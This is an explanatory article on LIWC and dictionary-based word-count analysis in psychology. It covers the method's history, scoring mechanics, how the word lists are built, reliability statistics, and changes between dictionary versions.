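# LIWC and dictionary-based text analysis: measuring psychological states from word counts, and the limits of the method

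## What LIWC is and the ideas it rests on

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC (pronounced "Luke"), is a computer program that measures how much of a text consists of certain kinds of words. The social psychologist James Pennebaker and Martha Francis wrote the first version in the early 1990s. Researchers have since run it on essays, speeches, blogs, novels and social media posts to study emotion, personality and mental health. By 2020 it was the most popular program of its type in psychology, according to the review *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis* (Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues, 2021).

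LIWC comes with a dictionary, a set of word lists, or categories, such as anxiety, sadness, articles and causation. The program checks every word of a text against the lists and reports the percentage of words that belong to each category. A 200-word diary entry with four words from the anxiety list scores 2 percent on anxiety. LIWC can score a thousand such entries in minutes, while a researcher would need weeks to read them all for signs of distress, and two readers would often disagree. Psychologists call LIWC's approach a dictionary method, or a closed-vocabulary method, because somebody drew up the lists before looking at the texts.

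The researcher now has a spreadsheet with a thousand rows and about a hundred columns, none of which measures distress. To learn about people from these percentages, the researcher has to assume that how often people use certain kinds of words reflects their state of mind. Some of these links are close to common sense. LIWC's *How It Works*, the makers' short account of the method, gives the example that someone who keeps writing "happy," "excited" and "elated" is probably happy. Other links are far from obvious. The makers also report that confident people of high standing use "you" words at relatively high rates and "me" words at relatively low ones.

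Pennebaker and his colleague Cindy Chung once put the assumption behind LIWC in a strong form, writing that words carry psychological information "independent of their semantic context." The forensic linguists Hunter and Grant (2025) dispute this in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective for the analysis of large online datasets ...?* LIWC counts "mad" as an anger word even when the writer is mad about a new boyfriend. Its makers accept this, but argue that a writer in love will probably use many other happy words and few other angry ones, so the error barely changes the totals. Hunter and Grant reply that audience, genre and topic also affect word choice, so the other words in a text will not always offset the error. The disagreement is about how often they do, and only evidence on particular categories and kinds of text can settle it.

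### Scoring words before LIWC

Psychologists had been looking for hidden states in people's language since Freud wrote about slips of the tongue. Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, trace more systematic work to the 1950s, when Louis Gottschalk, Goldine Gleser and colleagues developed a way to score speech by hand. A patient talked into a tape recorder for five minutes, saying whatever came to mind. Assistants transcribed the tape and divided it into grammatical phrases, and judges decided whether each phrase expressed themes such as fear of death or hostility toward oneself. Psychiatrists later used the scores in diagnosing cognitive impairment and alcohol abuse. Attempts to automate the judging produced only modest agreement with the human scorers.

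Philip Stone and colleagues developed the General Inquirer in 1961 for Harvard's IBM 7090 mainframe. According to Rockwell and Sinclair's *The Beginnings of Content Analysis*, the program went through a text sentence by sentence, stripped common endings from the words, looked up the stems in a dictionary of categories and tagged the sentence with the categories it found. It could then print the percentage of each tag per document. One of its dictionaries, according to Evans's *Computer Environments for Content Analysis*, put "money," "industry" and "economy" under wealth, so each occurrence counted as a sign of concern with wealth. LIWC later eclipsed the General Inquirer but was in one respect less sophisticated. The General Inquirer had rules for telling apart the senses of common ambiguous words, while LIWC mostly just counts words.

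All three reviewers in a 1968 symposium attacked the General Inquirer, and one of them, James Merriman, warned of researchers "inserting our hypotheses into the data" and then pulling them out again. The objection applies to every dictionary method, including LIWC. Whoever puts "money" on the wealth list has decided in advance what talk of money means, and the count cannot show that the decision was right. A fixed list does make results repeatable, since two laboratories with the same list and the same text get the same number, but showing that the number measures what its label describes requires outside evidence. George Psathas defended the program a year later in *The General Inquirer: Useful or Not?* (1969), but even he advised against using it without a long-term commitment to research with computers, and few people ever used it.

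The physician Walter Weintraub spent a decade counting words by hand in political speeches and medical interviews. He focused on pronouns and articles, which most content analysts ignored, and noticed that the use of "I," "me" and "my" was associated with depression. Tausczik and Pennebaker credit him with the first truly transparent method of text analysis, but say his colleagues largely ignored it.

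### From expressive writing to LIWC-22

LIWC grew out of research on writing and health. In the 1980s Pennebaker found that people who wrote about traumatic experiences for 15 to 30 minutes a day, over three or four days, were in better physical health afterwards. *Writing About Emotional Experiences as a Therapeutic Process* (Pennebaker, 1997) summarizes a decade of such experiments. They left him with hundreds of essays, and he wanted to know whether something in the writing predicted whose health would improve. He first asked judges to rate the essays for qualities such as coherence, optimism and insight. Even well-trained judges disagreed on most of these qualities. The rating was also slow and expensive, and reading one sad story after another tended to depress the judges.

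So Francis and Pennebaker wrote a program to analyze the essays. They first planned to measure only the percentages of positive and negative emotion words, but within weeks the plan had grown from two categories to more than 80. Panels of judges sorted the words between 1992 and 1994. Pennebaker and Francis (1999) report in *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC)*, the manual for an early commercial release, that the people who benefited most used many positive emotion words, a moderate number of negative ones and, above all, a rising number of thinking words from the first day to the last. Much later research followed this approach, treating words such as "because" and "realize" as traces of a mental process, here making sense of a bad experience, whatever the essay's topic.

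The archive of manuals on LIWC's website begins with that 1999 edition, followed by LIWC2001, LIWC2007, LIWC2015 and the current version, LIWC-22, which came out on February 19, 2022. Over that time the dictionary grew from 2,290 words and word stems to more than 12,000 entries. The makers still maintain the program, and an August 2025 update added a tool for extracting themes from a collection of texts, according to LIWC's *Release Notes*.

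LIWC is a commercial product. Pennebaker's company, Pennebaker Conglomerates, sold the 2015 version to researchers, while Receptiviti sold it to businesses. Pennebaker gave his profits from the research version to the psychology department of the University of Texas at Austin, according to *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015* (Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues, 2015). LIWC-22 is still split this way. Under the terms on LIWC's *Buy Now* page, students and staff may buy an academic license for university research, while everyone else, including charities and government agencies, has to go through Receptiviti. These commercial arrangements have some bearing on the evidence, because the people who make the program have also done most of the testing. Hunter and Grant found about 27,000 Google Scholar results for LIWC text analysis but no independent, systematic evaluation of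 its reliability.

### Function words and content words, states and traits

Much LIWC research relies on the distinction between content words and function words. Content words are nouns, main verbs, adjectives and most adverbs, and they convey the topic. Function words are the short, common words that hold a sentence together: pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. In Tausczik and Pennebaker's example, "It was a dark and stormy night," the words "dark," "stormy" and "night" describe the scene, and the other four are function words.

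Chung and Pennebaker (2007), in *The Psychological Functions of Function Words*, estimate that the average English speaker has a vocabulary of well over 100,000 words. Fewer than 400 of these are function words, but they make up over half of daily speech. Other counts range from under 200 to about 500 function words, depending on what the counter includes, but in all of them function words make up roughly half of the words people use.

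Chung and Pennebaker think function words carry style. In their example, one speaker says "I'd have to say that I like ice cream," and another finds eating a scoop "certainly quite satisfactory." Both express the same opinion, but the first sounds tentative and the second stiff. Speakers rarely notice their own articles and pronouns, so these are hard to fake. They are also easier to measure because they are so frequent. In 500 words drawn at random from Facebook posts, Eichstaedt and colleagues found 56 pronouns and only 11 words of negative emotion, and the larger count varies proportionally less between samples. This doesn't prove that function words reveal character. Chung and Pennebaker describe the links as correlational and allow that changes in a speaker's goals or situation might cause them, though they doubt it because the links appear in such a wide range of texts.

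Psychologists also distinguish states from traits. A state is a passing condition, such as feeling anxious this afternoon, and a trait is a lasting disposition, such as being an anxious person. A LIWC score describes a text and does not show which of the two it reflects. A single diary entry may reflect a bad day, so only an average over entries from many days begins to give evidence of the diarist's traits.

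### Correlation, validity and incremental value

Researchers usually express the link between a word score and another measure as a correlation, r. They convert each person's two values to distances from the average, in standard deviations, multiply the pair together, and average the products over everyone. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a straight line through the data predicts nothing. The square of r is the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for, so an r of .2, a common size in this field, corresponds to 4 percent. Predicting each diarist's distress from a score with r = .2 would typically give errors only about 2 percent smaller than guessing the average every time.

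A score is valid if it measures what it is named after. Researchers test this by comparing scores with self-reports, observers' ratings and outcomes. Self-reports, usually questionnaires, come from the person who knows most, but that person may be unwilling to tell. Observers' ratings avoid that problem, but a judge who rates the same essay that LIWC counted can't see what the writer left out either. Outcomes such as a diagnosis, a grade or a visit to the doctor are the most independent of the text, but they have so many causes that no word count could be expected to predict them closely.

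*Cognitive, Emotional, and Language Processes in Disclosure* (1996) reports an early test of LIWC's validity. Pennebaker and Francis had 72 first-year students write on three consecutive days, some about their deepest feelings on coming to college and the others, unemotionally, about any object or event. Four judges rated the essays. Across all 210 essays, LIWC's negative emotion score correlated with the judges' ratings at .75, which is 56 percent of the variance. But the instructions had made one group's essays emotional and the other's flat, so any measure that could tell the two groups apart would have done well. Within each group the correlation averaged .38, or 14 percent of the variance. The correlation for sadness fell from .66 to .29. Some of the drop is to be expected, since essays written to the same instructions differ less. The correlation for family words barely changed, from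 .81 to .80, presumably because judging how much an essay is about family is much like counting its mentions of mothers and brothers.

A valid score can still be useless if it repeats what a researcher already knows. Its incremental value is what it adds to a prediction once other measures are in use. Take a questionnaire that correlates at .5 with later depression and a word score that correlates with it at .2, and let the two correlate with each other at .3. The questionnaire alone accounts for 25 percent of the variance. For both together the formula is

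(.5² + .2² − 2 × .5 × .2 × .3) / (1 − .3²) = .253

or 25.3 percent. The word score is worth 4 percent by itself and only about a quarter of one percent on top of the questionnaire. Where nobody has a questionnaire, as with old letters or a million blog posts, the 4 percent may be all there is, and then it can be well worth having.

### Describing texts, comparing groups, judging one person

People use LIWC scores in three ways, which need very different amounts of evidence. Describing texts needs the least. First-person singular words make up 1.6 percent of Lincoln's inaugural address and 7 percent of a transcript from Howard Stern's radio show, and apart from counting errors, these percentages are accurate. Norms help readers judge whether a score such as 2 percent is high. For example, Pennebaker and Francis found that negative emotion words made up 2.6 percent of essays about emotional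 topics and 0.6 percent of essays about trivial ones. Interpreting the scores is harder. In their guide to the output, LIWC's makers call most of the variables reasonably straightforward but the psychological meaning of pronouns "less clear."

Comparing groups requires scores that carry only a little information about people. Women use more social words than men on average, and LIWC can detect that difference despite many miscounted words, as long as the miscounts are about equally common in both groups. Weak correlations can be detected too. With 200 people, a true correlation of .2 will pass the usual significance test about four times in five. Comparisons can mislead, however, when the groups differ in some other way. If a depressed group wrote about its illness and a healthy group wrote about its holidays, their scores would differ on nearly every list in the dictionary.

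The researcher with the diaries set out to judge individual people, which is much harder. Suppose the researcher wants to find the 100 most distressed of the 1,000 diarists, and the word score correlates with distress at .2. If both measures follow a bell curve, the 100 highest-scoring entries will include about 17 of those people and miss the other 83. A random selection would include about 10, so the score does much better than chance by the standards of a journal article.

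Scores from short texts are even less reliable. Anxiety words averaged 0.4 percent in the 1999 norms, or less than one word in a 200-word diary entry, so a single "nervous" can move a writer from the bottom of the ranking to above the middle. LIWC's makers recommend skepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words and consider 10,000 words far more reliable than 100. Among the sample files on the 1999 program disk, a 98-word poem by Sylvia Plath has no first-person pronouns, while they make up 13.5 percent of a 237-word poem by Anne Sexton. This is weak evidence that Sexton was the more self-absorbed of the two, because other poems could have given different results.

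Tausczik and Pennebaker themselves say the measurement is too imprecise to rely on heavily for detecting people's "true selves," but some users need it for that purpose. Hunter and Grant found nearly a thousand scholarly references in a search for LIWC and extremism, and much of the work in this area aims to give police and security services methods for investigation and prevention, which often require assessing one particular person.

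## How a text becomes a set of scores

LIWC scores a text in four steps. It splits the text into words, looks each word up in its dictionary, adds one to the count of every category the word belongs to, and divides each count by the total number of words. LIWC's makers described the same loop in their manual for the 2007 version, when a page of text already took a fraction of a second. For any category,

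category score = 100 × (words in the text that belong to the category) / (all words in the text)

Anyone with the dictionary could score a text by hand, but each step involves choices that affect the result, especially when the text is short.

### Splitting the text

The formula needs a total word count, and programs count words differently. Pennebaker, Booth and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count*, the operator's manual for the 2015 version, tried four counters on the sentence "The red-shirted lawyer gave her ex-boyfriend $300 out of pity :(" and got 9, 10, 11 and 12 words. LIWC counted 12. It split "red-shirted" in two because the word was not in its dictionary, kept "ex-boyfriend" whole because that word was, and counted the sad face as a word. A category that contained only "pity" would score 8.3 percent with a total of 12 and 11.1 percent with a total of 9. In a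 text of 1,000 words, a few such differences hardly affect the scores.

LIWC also converts everything to lower case, so the name "Will" and the verb "will" become the same word. It can't match a misspelled word, and Pennebaker and colleagues advise users to correct common words but not to worry much about it. If 100 people write 1,000 words each and 1 percent of the words contain errors, correcting them will probably change the results little. The 2015 version treats "Sally's" in "Sally's going to the store" as a possessive, as in "Sally's shoes," so the manual advises changing it to "Sally is." Hunter and Grant had to separate words joined by a slash, as in "dog/cat," before LIWC-22 could read them. They point out that in a legal dispute such cleaning could amount to altering the evidence.

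The user also decides what counts as one text. Suppose the researcher with the thousand diarists has a spreadsheet with one row per person and one column per day. By default, LIWC-22 joins the columns in each row and scores them as a single text, which is fine for studying traits but hides any change from day to day. One setting makes it score each cell separately, and another cuts long texts into segments, each with its own row of scores.

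### Looking the words up

The dictionary is essentially a large table. In LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench*, a guide for users building their own dictionaries, each row is a word, each column is a category, and an X marks a word as belonging to a category. For example, the row for "learn" has an X under "school." LIWC-22's table has more than 12,000 rows and over 100 columns.

Most dictionary entries are whole words, but some are stems, phrases or emoticons. An asterisk marks a stem, which matches any word that begins with those letters, so "hungr*" matches "hungry," "hungrier" and "hungriest." Stems save the makers from listing every form of a word, but they can match unintended words, as when "thank*" matches "Thanksgiving." Phrases let the dictionary treat "kind of" as a hedge, separately from "kind" as a compliment. The 2015 version counts such a phrase as one word, which slightly lowers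 the total word count.

LIWC matches each word of a text to at most one dictionary entry. If a user of the 2015 version puts "thank*" under gratitude and "Thanksgiving" under holidays, the program counts every "Thanksgiving" as gratitude only. Phrases seem to have a similar effect in LIWC-22. Hunter and Grant noticed that it counted "you mean" as a cognition phrase and then did not count the "you" as a social word, although it is on the social list. It also counted "civil war" under power, and "war" no longer counted toward affect, the broad category for positive and negative words.

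A single match can raise many scores, because a word can belong to any number of categories. LIWC counts "celebrate" as both a positive emotion word and an achievement word. The LIWC-22 manual gives the example of "cried," which belongs to ten categories, including sadness, negative emotion, verbs and past focus. One "cried" in a 200-word diary entry adds half a percentage point to each of the ten. In the 2015 version, whose dictionary had almost 6,400 entries, Pennebaker and colleagues put the word in only five categories. Some of the increase comes from broad categories added above the old ones, so the same word now raises more scores without telling the researcher anything more about the writer.

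### Why the percentages overlap

Many categories are part of larger ones. Sadness is part of negative emotion, which is part of emotion, which is part of affect, so every sadness word raises at least four scores. Affect also includes positive or negative words that don't name a feeling.

*Text Analysis of U.S. Presidents' Inaugural Addresses*, a tutorial for pyliwc, a Python package that runs LIWC, shows the output for a 19-word sentence. The sentence begins "On this day, we gather because we have chosen hope over fear" and goes on to prefer "unity of purpose" to "conflict and discord." Each word is 5.26 percent of the sentence, so dividing a category's score by 5.26 gives the number of words counted in it. Affect scores 15.79 percent, which is three words. Emotion has two words, which must be "hope" and "fear," and anxiety has one, "fear." The third affect word is presumably "conflict" or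 "discord," which LIWC-22 treats as negative in tone but not as an emotion.

The percentages sum to more than 100 because the categories overlap. Function words make up 52.63 percent of the sentence, and the broader linguistic category that contains them makes up 63.16 percent. A parent category can also score lower than the sum of its subcategories. The output has two causation words, one tentative word and one discrepancy word (a word like "should" that contrasts what is with what might be), but their parent category, cognitive processes, contains only three words, not four. One word must be on two of the smaller lists, and the parent counts it once. Adding up the smaller scores would give 21 percent instead of 16.

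Overlap between categories also creates correlations that have nothing to do with psychology. The affiliation category, which is meant to reflect a need to connect with others, has over 350 entries, but two of its three matches in this sentence are the word "we." Texts that use "we" often will tend to score high on affiliation. If a study finds that happy couples score higher on both "we" and affiliation, it may be reporting the same result twice.

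Scores also depend on the version of the dictionary. pyliwc's *Text Analysis using custom dictionaries* runs the same sentence through the 2015 dictionary, which can still be loaded into LIWC-22. The score for drives, a category that covers affiliation, achievement and power, is 31.58 percent with the old dictionary and 15.79 percent with the new one. Two words count toward power and one toward achievement under the old dictionary, but none count toward either under the new one. A researcher therefore can't compare a drives score from a 2016 article with one from 2026 without rerunning the texts through the same dictionary.

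### One sentence scored by hand

Take the sentence "I hope we know how to help, but I worry." It has ten words, so each is worth 10 percent. The LIWC-22 manual gives most of them as examples of particular categories:

| Category | Words counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | I, I | 20% |
| Positive emotion | hope | 10% |
| Anxiety | worry | 10% |
| Insight | know, how | 20% |
| Affiliation | we, help | 20% |

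Words in the smaller categories also count toward the larger ones, so negative emotion is at least 10 percent because of "worry," and emotion is at least 20 percent because of "hope" and "worry." The full dictionary may add more. Judging by Hunter and Grant's checks, LIWC-22 would count "to" as a preposition, although here it only marks an infinitive. "Hope" probably also counts as a word about the future, since pyliwc's 19-word sentence has one such word and "hope" is the most plausible candidate.

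An anxiety score of 10 percent is 77 times the average in the manual's collection of reference texts, which is 0.13 percent, or about one word in 770. This sentence scores that high because of a single anxiety word. The 1999 average was higher, at 0.4 percent, but the difference is not evidence that people have become less anxious, because the makers have since changed both the word lists and the reference texts. A score is therefore best compared only with norms from the same version.

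Words this rare are of little use for ranking the thousand diarists. If the diarists used anxiety words at random and at the average rate, about 770 of them would use none in a 200-word entry and would tie for last place. Everyone else would score at least 0.5 percent, nearly four times the average. Real diaries probably contain more anxiety words than the reference texts, which would break some of the ties.

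LIWC reports a few columns differently. Word count is a plain number, sentence length is an average, and the four summary variables are on a scale from 1 to 99. LIWC leaves some of the summary variables blank when a text is as short as "Stop."

### What the count discards

LIWC would give the same percentages if the speaker in pyliwc's example had chosen fear over hope, because it counts both words either way. It finds one positive word and two negative ones in the original, hopeful sentence, so it gives the sentence a Tone score of 1, the lowest possible. Except where LIWC matches whole phrases, shuffling the words of a diary entry would not change its category scores.

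LIWC also ignores grammar. Hunter and Grant note that it neither labels words by part of speech nor works out sentence structure, although both are standard early steps in other programs. It therefore can't connect "not" to "happy" in "not happy", or identify whose feelings a sentence describes. "I never worry" has one anxiety word in three and scores 33 percent, while "I have begun to worry" has one in five and scores 20 percent. The person who denies being anxious gets the higher score because the denial is shorter. Similarly, a writer who mentions a fear once and then describes the weather for a page will score lower than one who mentions it once and stops.

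Word counts also miss intent. A sarcastic "wonderful" counts the same as a sincere one, and a diarist who quotes a frightened friend is scored for the friend's anxiety words. A sentence can convey a feeling without an obvious word for it, as "I haven't slept since the letter came" conveys anxiety. Hunter and Grant give the example of white nationalists who use numbers as code for hateful slogans, where LIWC counts the codes only as numbers.

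Researchers can recover some of this by looking at the words themselves. The 2015 version of LIWC could highlight the words it counted, and LIWC-22 has a tool, the Contextualizer, that shows each counted word with the words around it. A researcher might find, for example, that half of a group's anger words come from a song lyric. The scores change only if someone edits the text or the dictionary. Hunter and Grant say that researchers have been able to check LIWC's counting for nearly a decade but seem to have rarely done so.

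### What coverage shows

The "Dic" column gives a text's coverage, the percentage of its words that match any entry in the dictionary. Coverage is usually between 80 and 90 percent. For four presidential inaugural addresses in pyliwc's documentation, coverage is 90 to 93 percent with the LIWC-22 dictionary and 88 to 90 percent with the 2015 one.

Low coverage is a useful warning that a text may be full of misspellings or jargon, or partly in another language. But it is normal with a dictionary for a narrow topic. In the custom dictionary tutorial, a dictionary of stereotypes matches only 5 of the 19 words in the sentence about hope and fear.

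High coverage is much less informative than low coverage. Any dictionary that lists nearly all the function words could have high coverage, even if its list of emotion words were poor. The sentence "This is a sample text for LIWC analysis" scores 100 percent because every word is in the dictionary, apparently including "LIWC," but it contains no information about anyone's feelings.

Coverage also counts a word as found if it is on any list, even if it is missing from a list where it belongs. Hunter and Grant found "invaded" under power but not under verbs, so the word raises coverage but not the verb score. Pennebaker and colleagues say the dictionaries mostly leave out proper names, technical terms and rare words, so the uncovered words are not a random sample of the text. If a diarist's troubles all involve a man named Gary and a drug called lorazepam, the two most informative words in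 the diary may be in the 10 percent that LIWC does not recognize.

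## How the word lists are built, and whether they hold together

Small groups of judges voted on which words to include in LIWC's lists, and statistics helped the developers find words to add or drop. Ryan Boyd, Pennebaker and two colleagues describe the procedure for the current version in the LIWC-22 manual.

### Choosing the words

The LIWC team began by collecting words for every category. For earlier versions, they had taken words from emotion questionnaires, *Roget's Thesaurus* and ordinary dictionaries, and brainstormed more (Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues, 2007, *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007*). Three or four judges then voted on whether each word fitted its category, and a word stayed if most of them agreed. Next, the team checked how often the words appeared in real texts, because a word that nobody uses adds nothing to a score. They looked for missed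 words among the 5,000 most common words in their texts, and the judges voted on the promising ones. They then calculated how strongly the words in each category correlated with one another, reconsidered those that correlated weakly, and repeated the whole procedure to catch mistakes.

According to the 2015 manual, Pennebaker and colleagues correlated each common word with every category, and a positive correlation made the word a candidate for that category. Suppose "deadline" tends to appear in texts that contain many anxiety words. The judges then have to decide whether "deadline" expresses anxiety or is just something anxious people write about, because the correlation alone can't distinguish the two.

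The panels that rate LIWC's words have always been small, with three judges in the 1990s, four to eight in 2015, and three or four for LIWC-22. In the 1990s, a word was kept if two of the three judges voted for it. In a second round, the judges' agreement ranged from 93 percent for insight words to 100 percent for categories such as death and religion. But these words had already passed the first vote, which left little to disagree about. Agreement also shows only that the judges understood a word the same way, and people who write the word may mean something else.

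The makers saw no need for judges to rate grammatical categories such as articles and pronouns, since any grammar book lists those words. In 2015 they also exempted these categories from the step that removed badly fitting words.

For LIWC-22, the makers assembled a new test corpus, a collection of texts for trying out the dictionary. It contains about 31 million words, with 1,000 texts from each of 15 sources, including blogs, novels, tweets and newspaper articles. The 2015 corpus was larger, at 231 million words, but more than half of those came from blogs. The new corpus is better balanced, but it is not public.

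### What internal consistency measures

If the words on the anger list all reflect anger, people who use one of them should tend to use the others. Psychologists call this internal consistency, and they usually measure it with a number called Cronbach's alpha. For a list of *k* words,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single words / variance of the total score)

Variance measures how much a quantity differs from text to text. If the words' frequencies are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the total, the fraction equals 1, and alpha is 0. If the frequencies rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1.

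Researchers can calculate alpha from the percentage of a text that each word makes up, or only from whether each word appears. With yes-or-no data, alpha is identical to the KR-20 formula, as *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), a paper on testing students' knowledge, points out.

Suppose an anger list has two words, "angry" and "furious," and four people each write a page. Ann uses both words, Ben uses only "angry," and Carol and Dan use neither. The variances of the two words are .25 and .1875, and the variance of the writers' totals is .6875, so KR-20 is 2 × (1 − .4375 / .6875), or .73. Now suppose Ann uses only "angry" and Carol uses only "furious." Three of the four writers now use an anger word, up from two, but KR-20 falls to −2.67 because no writer uses both words.

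Real writers often behave like Ann and Carol in the second case. A questionnaire about anger contains ten questions about the same feeling, and researchers expect similar answers to them. Someone writing a diary says "I was furious" and moves on to what happened next. Pennebaker and his co-authors wrote in 2007 that "Saying the same thing over and over again is generally bad form." They therefore think the acceptable alpha should be lower for a word list than for a questionnaire, where researchers usually want at least .70.

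The three English articles, "a," "an" and "the," clearly belong together, yet their alpha was .14 in 2007 and .05 in 2015. A low alpha therefore doesn't by itself show that a list is bad. A very high alpha isn't always desirable either. A list of near-synonyms for "furious" might be highly consistent in long texts and still miss people who are only irritated. According to *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory*, pushing alpha above about .80 usually makes a test less useful or less valid.

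### Is KR-20 too generous?

LIWC's developers have reported consistency in three ways since 2007. In each manual, they gave an alpha based on percentages, which they consider too low, and a second, more favorable figure.

| Category | 2007 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | .55 / .92 | .16 / .53 | .30 / .82 |
| Anxiety | .33 / .89 | .31 / .73 | .37 / .80 |
| Lack | not in LIWC | not in LIWC | .03 / .65 |

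The first number in each pair is the alpha based on percentages. The second is based on presence or absence in 2007 and 2022, which makes it KR-20. In 2015 it came from the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliable a questionnaire would become if somebody added more questions of the same kind. The published figures fit a lengthening factor of six. For anxiety,

6 × .31 / (1 + 5 × .31) = .73

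So the corrected figure describes a hypothetical anxiety list with six times as many words. The formula raises every category's figure without changing their order, so it adds no information about which lists are better.

The makers' case for KR-20 is stronger. Some words on a list are hundreds of times more common than others. When alpha is calculated from percentages, the few common words account for most of the variance, and the many rare words have little effect on it even if they tend to appear together. KR-20 records only whether each word appears, so using "hate" twelve times in a text counts the same as using it once. Boyd and his co-authors think KR-20 comes closer to a category's true consistency.

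In 2007, Pennebaker and his co-authors warned that a measure based only on whether each word is present or absent can overestimate reliability, because a long text is more likely than a short one to contain any given word.

A made-up example shows how much differences in text length can raise KR-20. A list has 150 unrelated words, and every writer uses each word once per 100,000 words on average. Together the words make up 0.15 percent of the text, about the same as LIWC-22's anxiety words. Half the texts are 500 words long and half are 5,000, so any given word appears in about 0.5 percent of the short texts and 4.9 percent of the long ones. A text that contains one listed word is therefore probably long, which makes it more likely to contain others. KR-20 for this list is .74, even though all writers use the words at the same rate. It would be about zero if all the texts were equally long.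 An alpha based on percentages would also be about zero, because dividing by the word count removes the effect of length.

The texts in the LIWC-22 corpus must vary a good deal in length, since they include both novels and tweets. The category called lack, which covers expressions for being without something, has an alpha of .03 and a KR-20 of .65, much like the imaginary list. The alphas for anger (.30) and anxiety (.37) can't come from text length, so the words in each of these categories do seem to occur together more than chance would predict, although KR-20 probably exaggerates how much. LIWC's developers could largely settle the question by cutting every text to the same length and recalculating KR-20.

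Consistency figures also depend on the texts. The alpha for anger fell from .55 in the 2007 manual to .16 in the 2015 manual, even though the word list had hardly changed. When the makers ran both versions of the list on the same texts, the scores had a correlation of .97. Most of the drop must therefore come from the texts or from how the makers combined them. In 2015 they calculated alpha separately for each collection and averaged the results, which removes some of the differences between, say, novels and tweets.

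The makers also seem to have used the same 2015 texts both to find badly fitting words and to calculate the published figures. LIWC's guide to building custom dictionaries warns that a list tailored to one set of texts may do worse on others. The bias is probably small because the texts contain over 200 million words, and the makers report that the figures hardly changed between rounds of revision.

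For the researcher with the thousand diarists, internal consistency matters less than whether a person who scores high this week also scores high next week. Lazarevic and colleagues (2020) measured this stability in two ways. They recorded samples of 74 people's everyday speech over three days, and they had 250 people say or write whatever came to mind on ten occasions over two months. LIWC scores were more stable in the repeated task than in everyday speech. This makes sense, because the task was the same each time, while a person's day might include both a meeting and a quarrel. The everyday scores became more reliable when the researchers took the situation into account.

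### How much the categories changed

Every new version of LIWC changes the word lists, but the 2022 version changed them much more than the 2015 version did. To measure the changes, the makers scored the same texts with the old and new dictionaries and correlated the results.

| Category in LIWC-22 | Correlation, 2015 and 2022 | Correlation, 2007 and 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 1.00 | .99 |
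| Anger | .51 | .97 |
| Sadness | .48 | .92 |
| Certitude (formerly certainty) | .33 | .92 |
| Reward | .29 | new in 2015 |

The 2015 and 2022 pronoun scores are practically identical because English gains pronouns very slowly. For anger, the 2015 score accounts for only 26 percent of the variance in the 2022 score. For reward it accounts for 8 percent, so the two reward lists have little in common.

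LIWC-22 also renamed the certainty category "certitude." The 2015 list included "always" and "never," but LIWC-22 puts such all-or-nothing words in a new category. Certitude now consists mainly of words like "really" and "actually," which people use to insist on a point. A person can use many words from one category and few from the other.

The emotion scores changed because Boyd and his co-authors separated emotion from tone. The 2015 list of negative emotion words included "ugly" and "nasty," which express a negative judgment but don't name a feeling. The anger list included "kill." In the 2015 norms, anger words made up 0.49 percent of essays by people told to write about deeply emotional topics and 0.47 percent of articles in *The New York Times*. The newspaper's rate was probably that high because its journalists were reporting on wars and crimes, not because they were angry.

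LIWC-22 puts words with a positive or negative flavor in its tone categories and reserves its emotion categories for words that name or strongly imply a feeling. "Nasty" now affects only tone, while "sad" affects both tone and emotion. The older positive and negative emotion scores therefore resemble the new tone scores more closely than the new emotion scores, which kept the name. Studies in which the old scores matched people's reported feelings poorly prompted the change.

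Earlier versions of LIWC counted many swear words as anger. In the 2015 norms for Twitter, swear words made up 0.49 percent of all words and anger words 0.75 percent, so swearing could have accounted for up to about two-thirds of the anger score. But people also swear when they are delighted, or among friends. LIWC-22 gives swear words their own category within affect and no longer treats swearing as anger by default.

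The new emotion lists fit their names better but match fewer words in a text. Anxiety words averaged 0.31 percent of all words in the 2015 norms, more than twice the LIWC-22 figure, though differences between the reference texts may explain part of the drop.

These changes make older studies harder to replicate. Suppose a 2016 study of 200 people found a correlation of .2 between anger words and some outcome, and someone repeats it with LIWC-22. If the new anger score relates to the outcome only through its overlap with the old one, the expected correlation is .2 × .51, or about .10. A study of 200 people would detect that correlation only about three times in ten. A failed replication might then mean that the first result was a fluke, or only that the list had changed. The correlation could also rise if the new list measures anger better. Researchers can check by running the texts through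 both dictionaries.

Scores from two versions of the LIWC dictionary can correlate highly but have different averages. Words about the present averaged 8.1 percent of all words with the 2007 dictionary and 9.96 percent with the 2015 one, although the two scores correlated at .92.

Many researchers still use the older lists, sometimes without choosing to. Conversational Featurizer's *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) and Other Lexicons* describes a toolkit for analyzing conversations that uses the 2007 dictionary by default. Most of the translations in LIWC's online repository are of the 2007 or 2015 dictionary, so a study that compares English diaries scored with LIWC-22 to Dutch diaries scored with a translation may be applying a different definition of anger to each.

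### Custom dictionaries

Researchers who need a category that LIWC lacks can build their own. LIWC's Dictionary Workbench suggests words similar to those the user enters, calculates two measures of internal consistency (alpha and KR-20), and shows how often each word occurs. LIWC's developers tell users to be skeptical of the consistency scores, which can be low for a good list and high for a bad one. They recommend checking the individual words, because a few common ones often produce most of a category's score. If "learn" accounts for nearly all of a school category's score, the category mostly measures how often people write "learn."

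*The Grievance Dictionary* (2020) describes a custom dictionary with 22 categories for threatening language, such as murder, fixation and desperation. Its average alpha was .30 across 17,583 texts, close to the .34 average for LIWC2015. By this measure, LIWC's many revisions have given it little advantage over a new dictionary. *Translating the Grievance Dictionary* (2025) reports that the murder category had an alpha of .35 in English and, after translation, .32 in Dutch, .24 in German and .14 in Italian. For fixation, the Italian alpha was slightly below zero. Words that tend to appear together in one language may not do so in another, though differences between the test texts may account for some of the decline.

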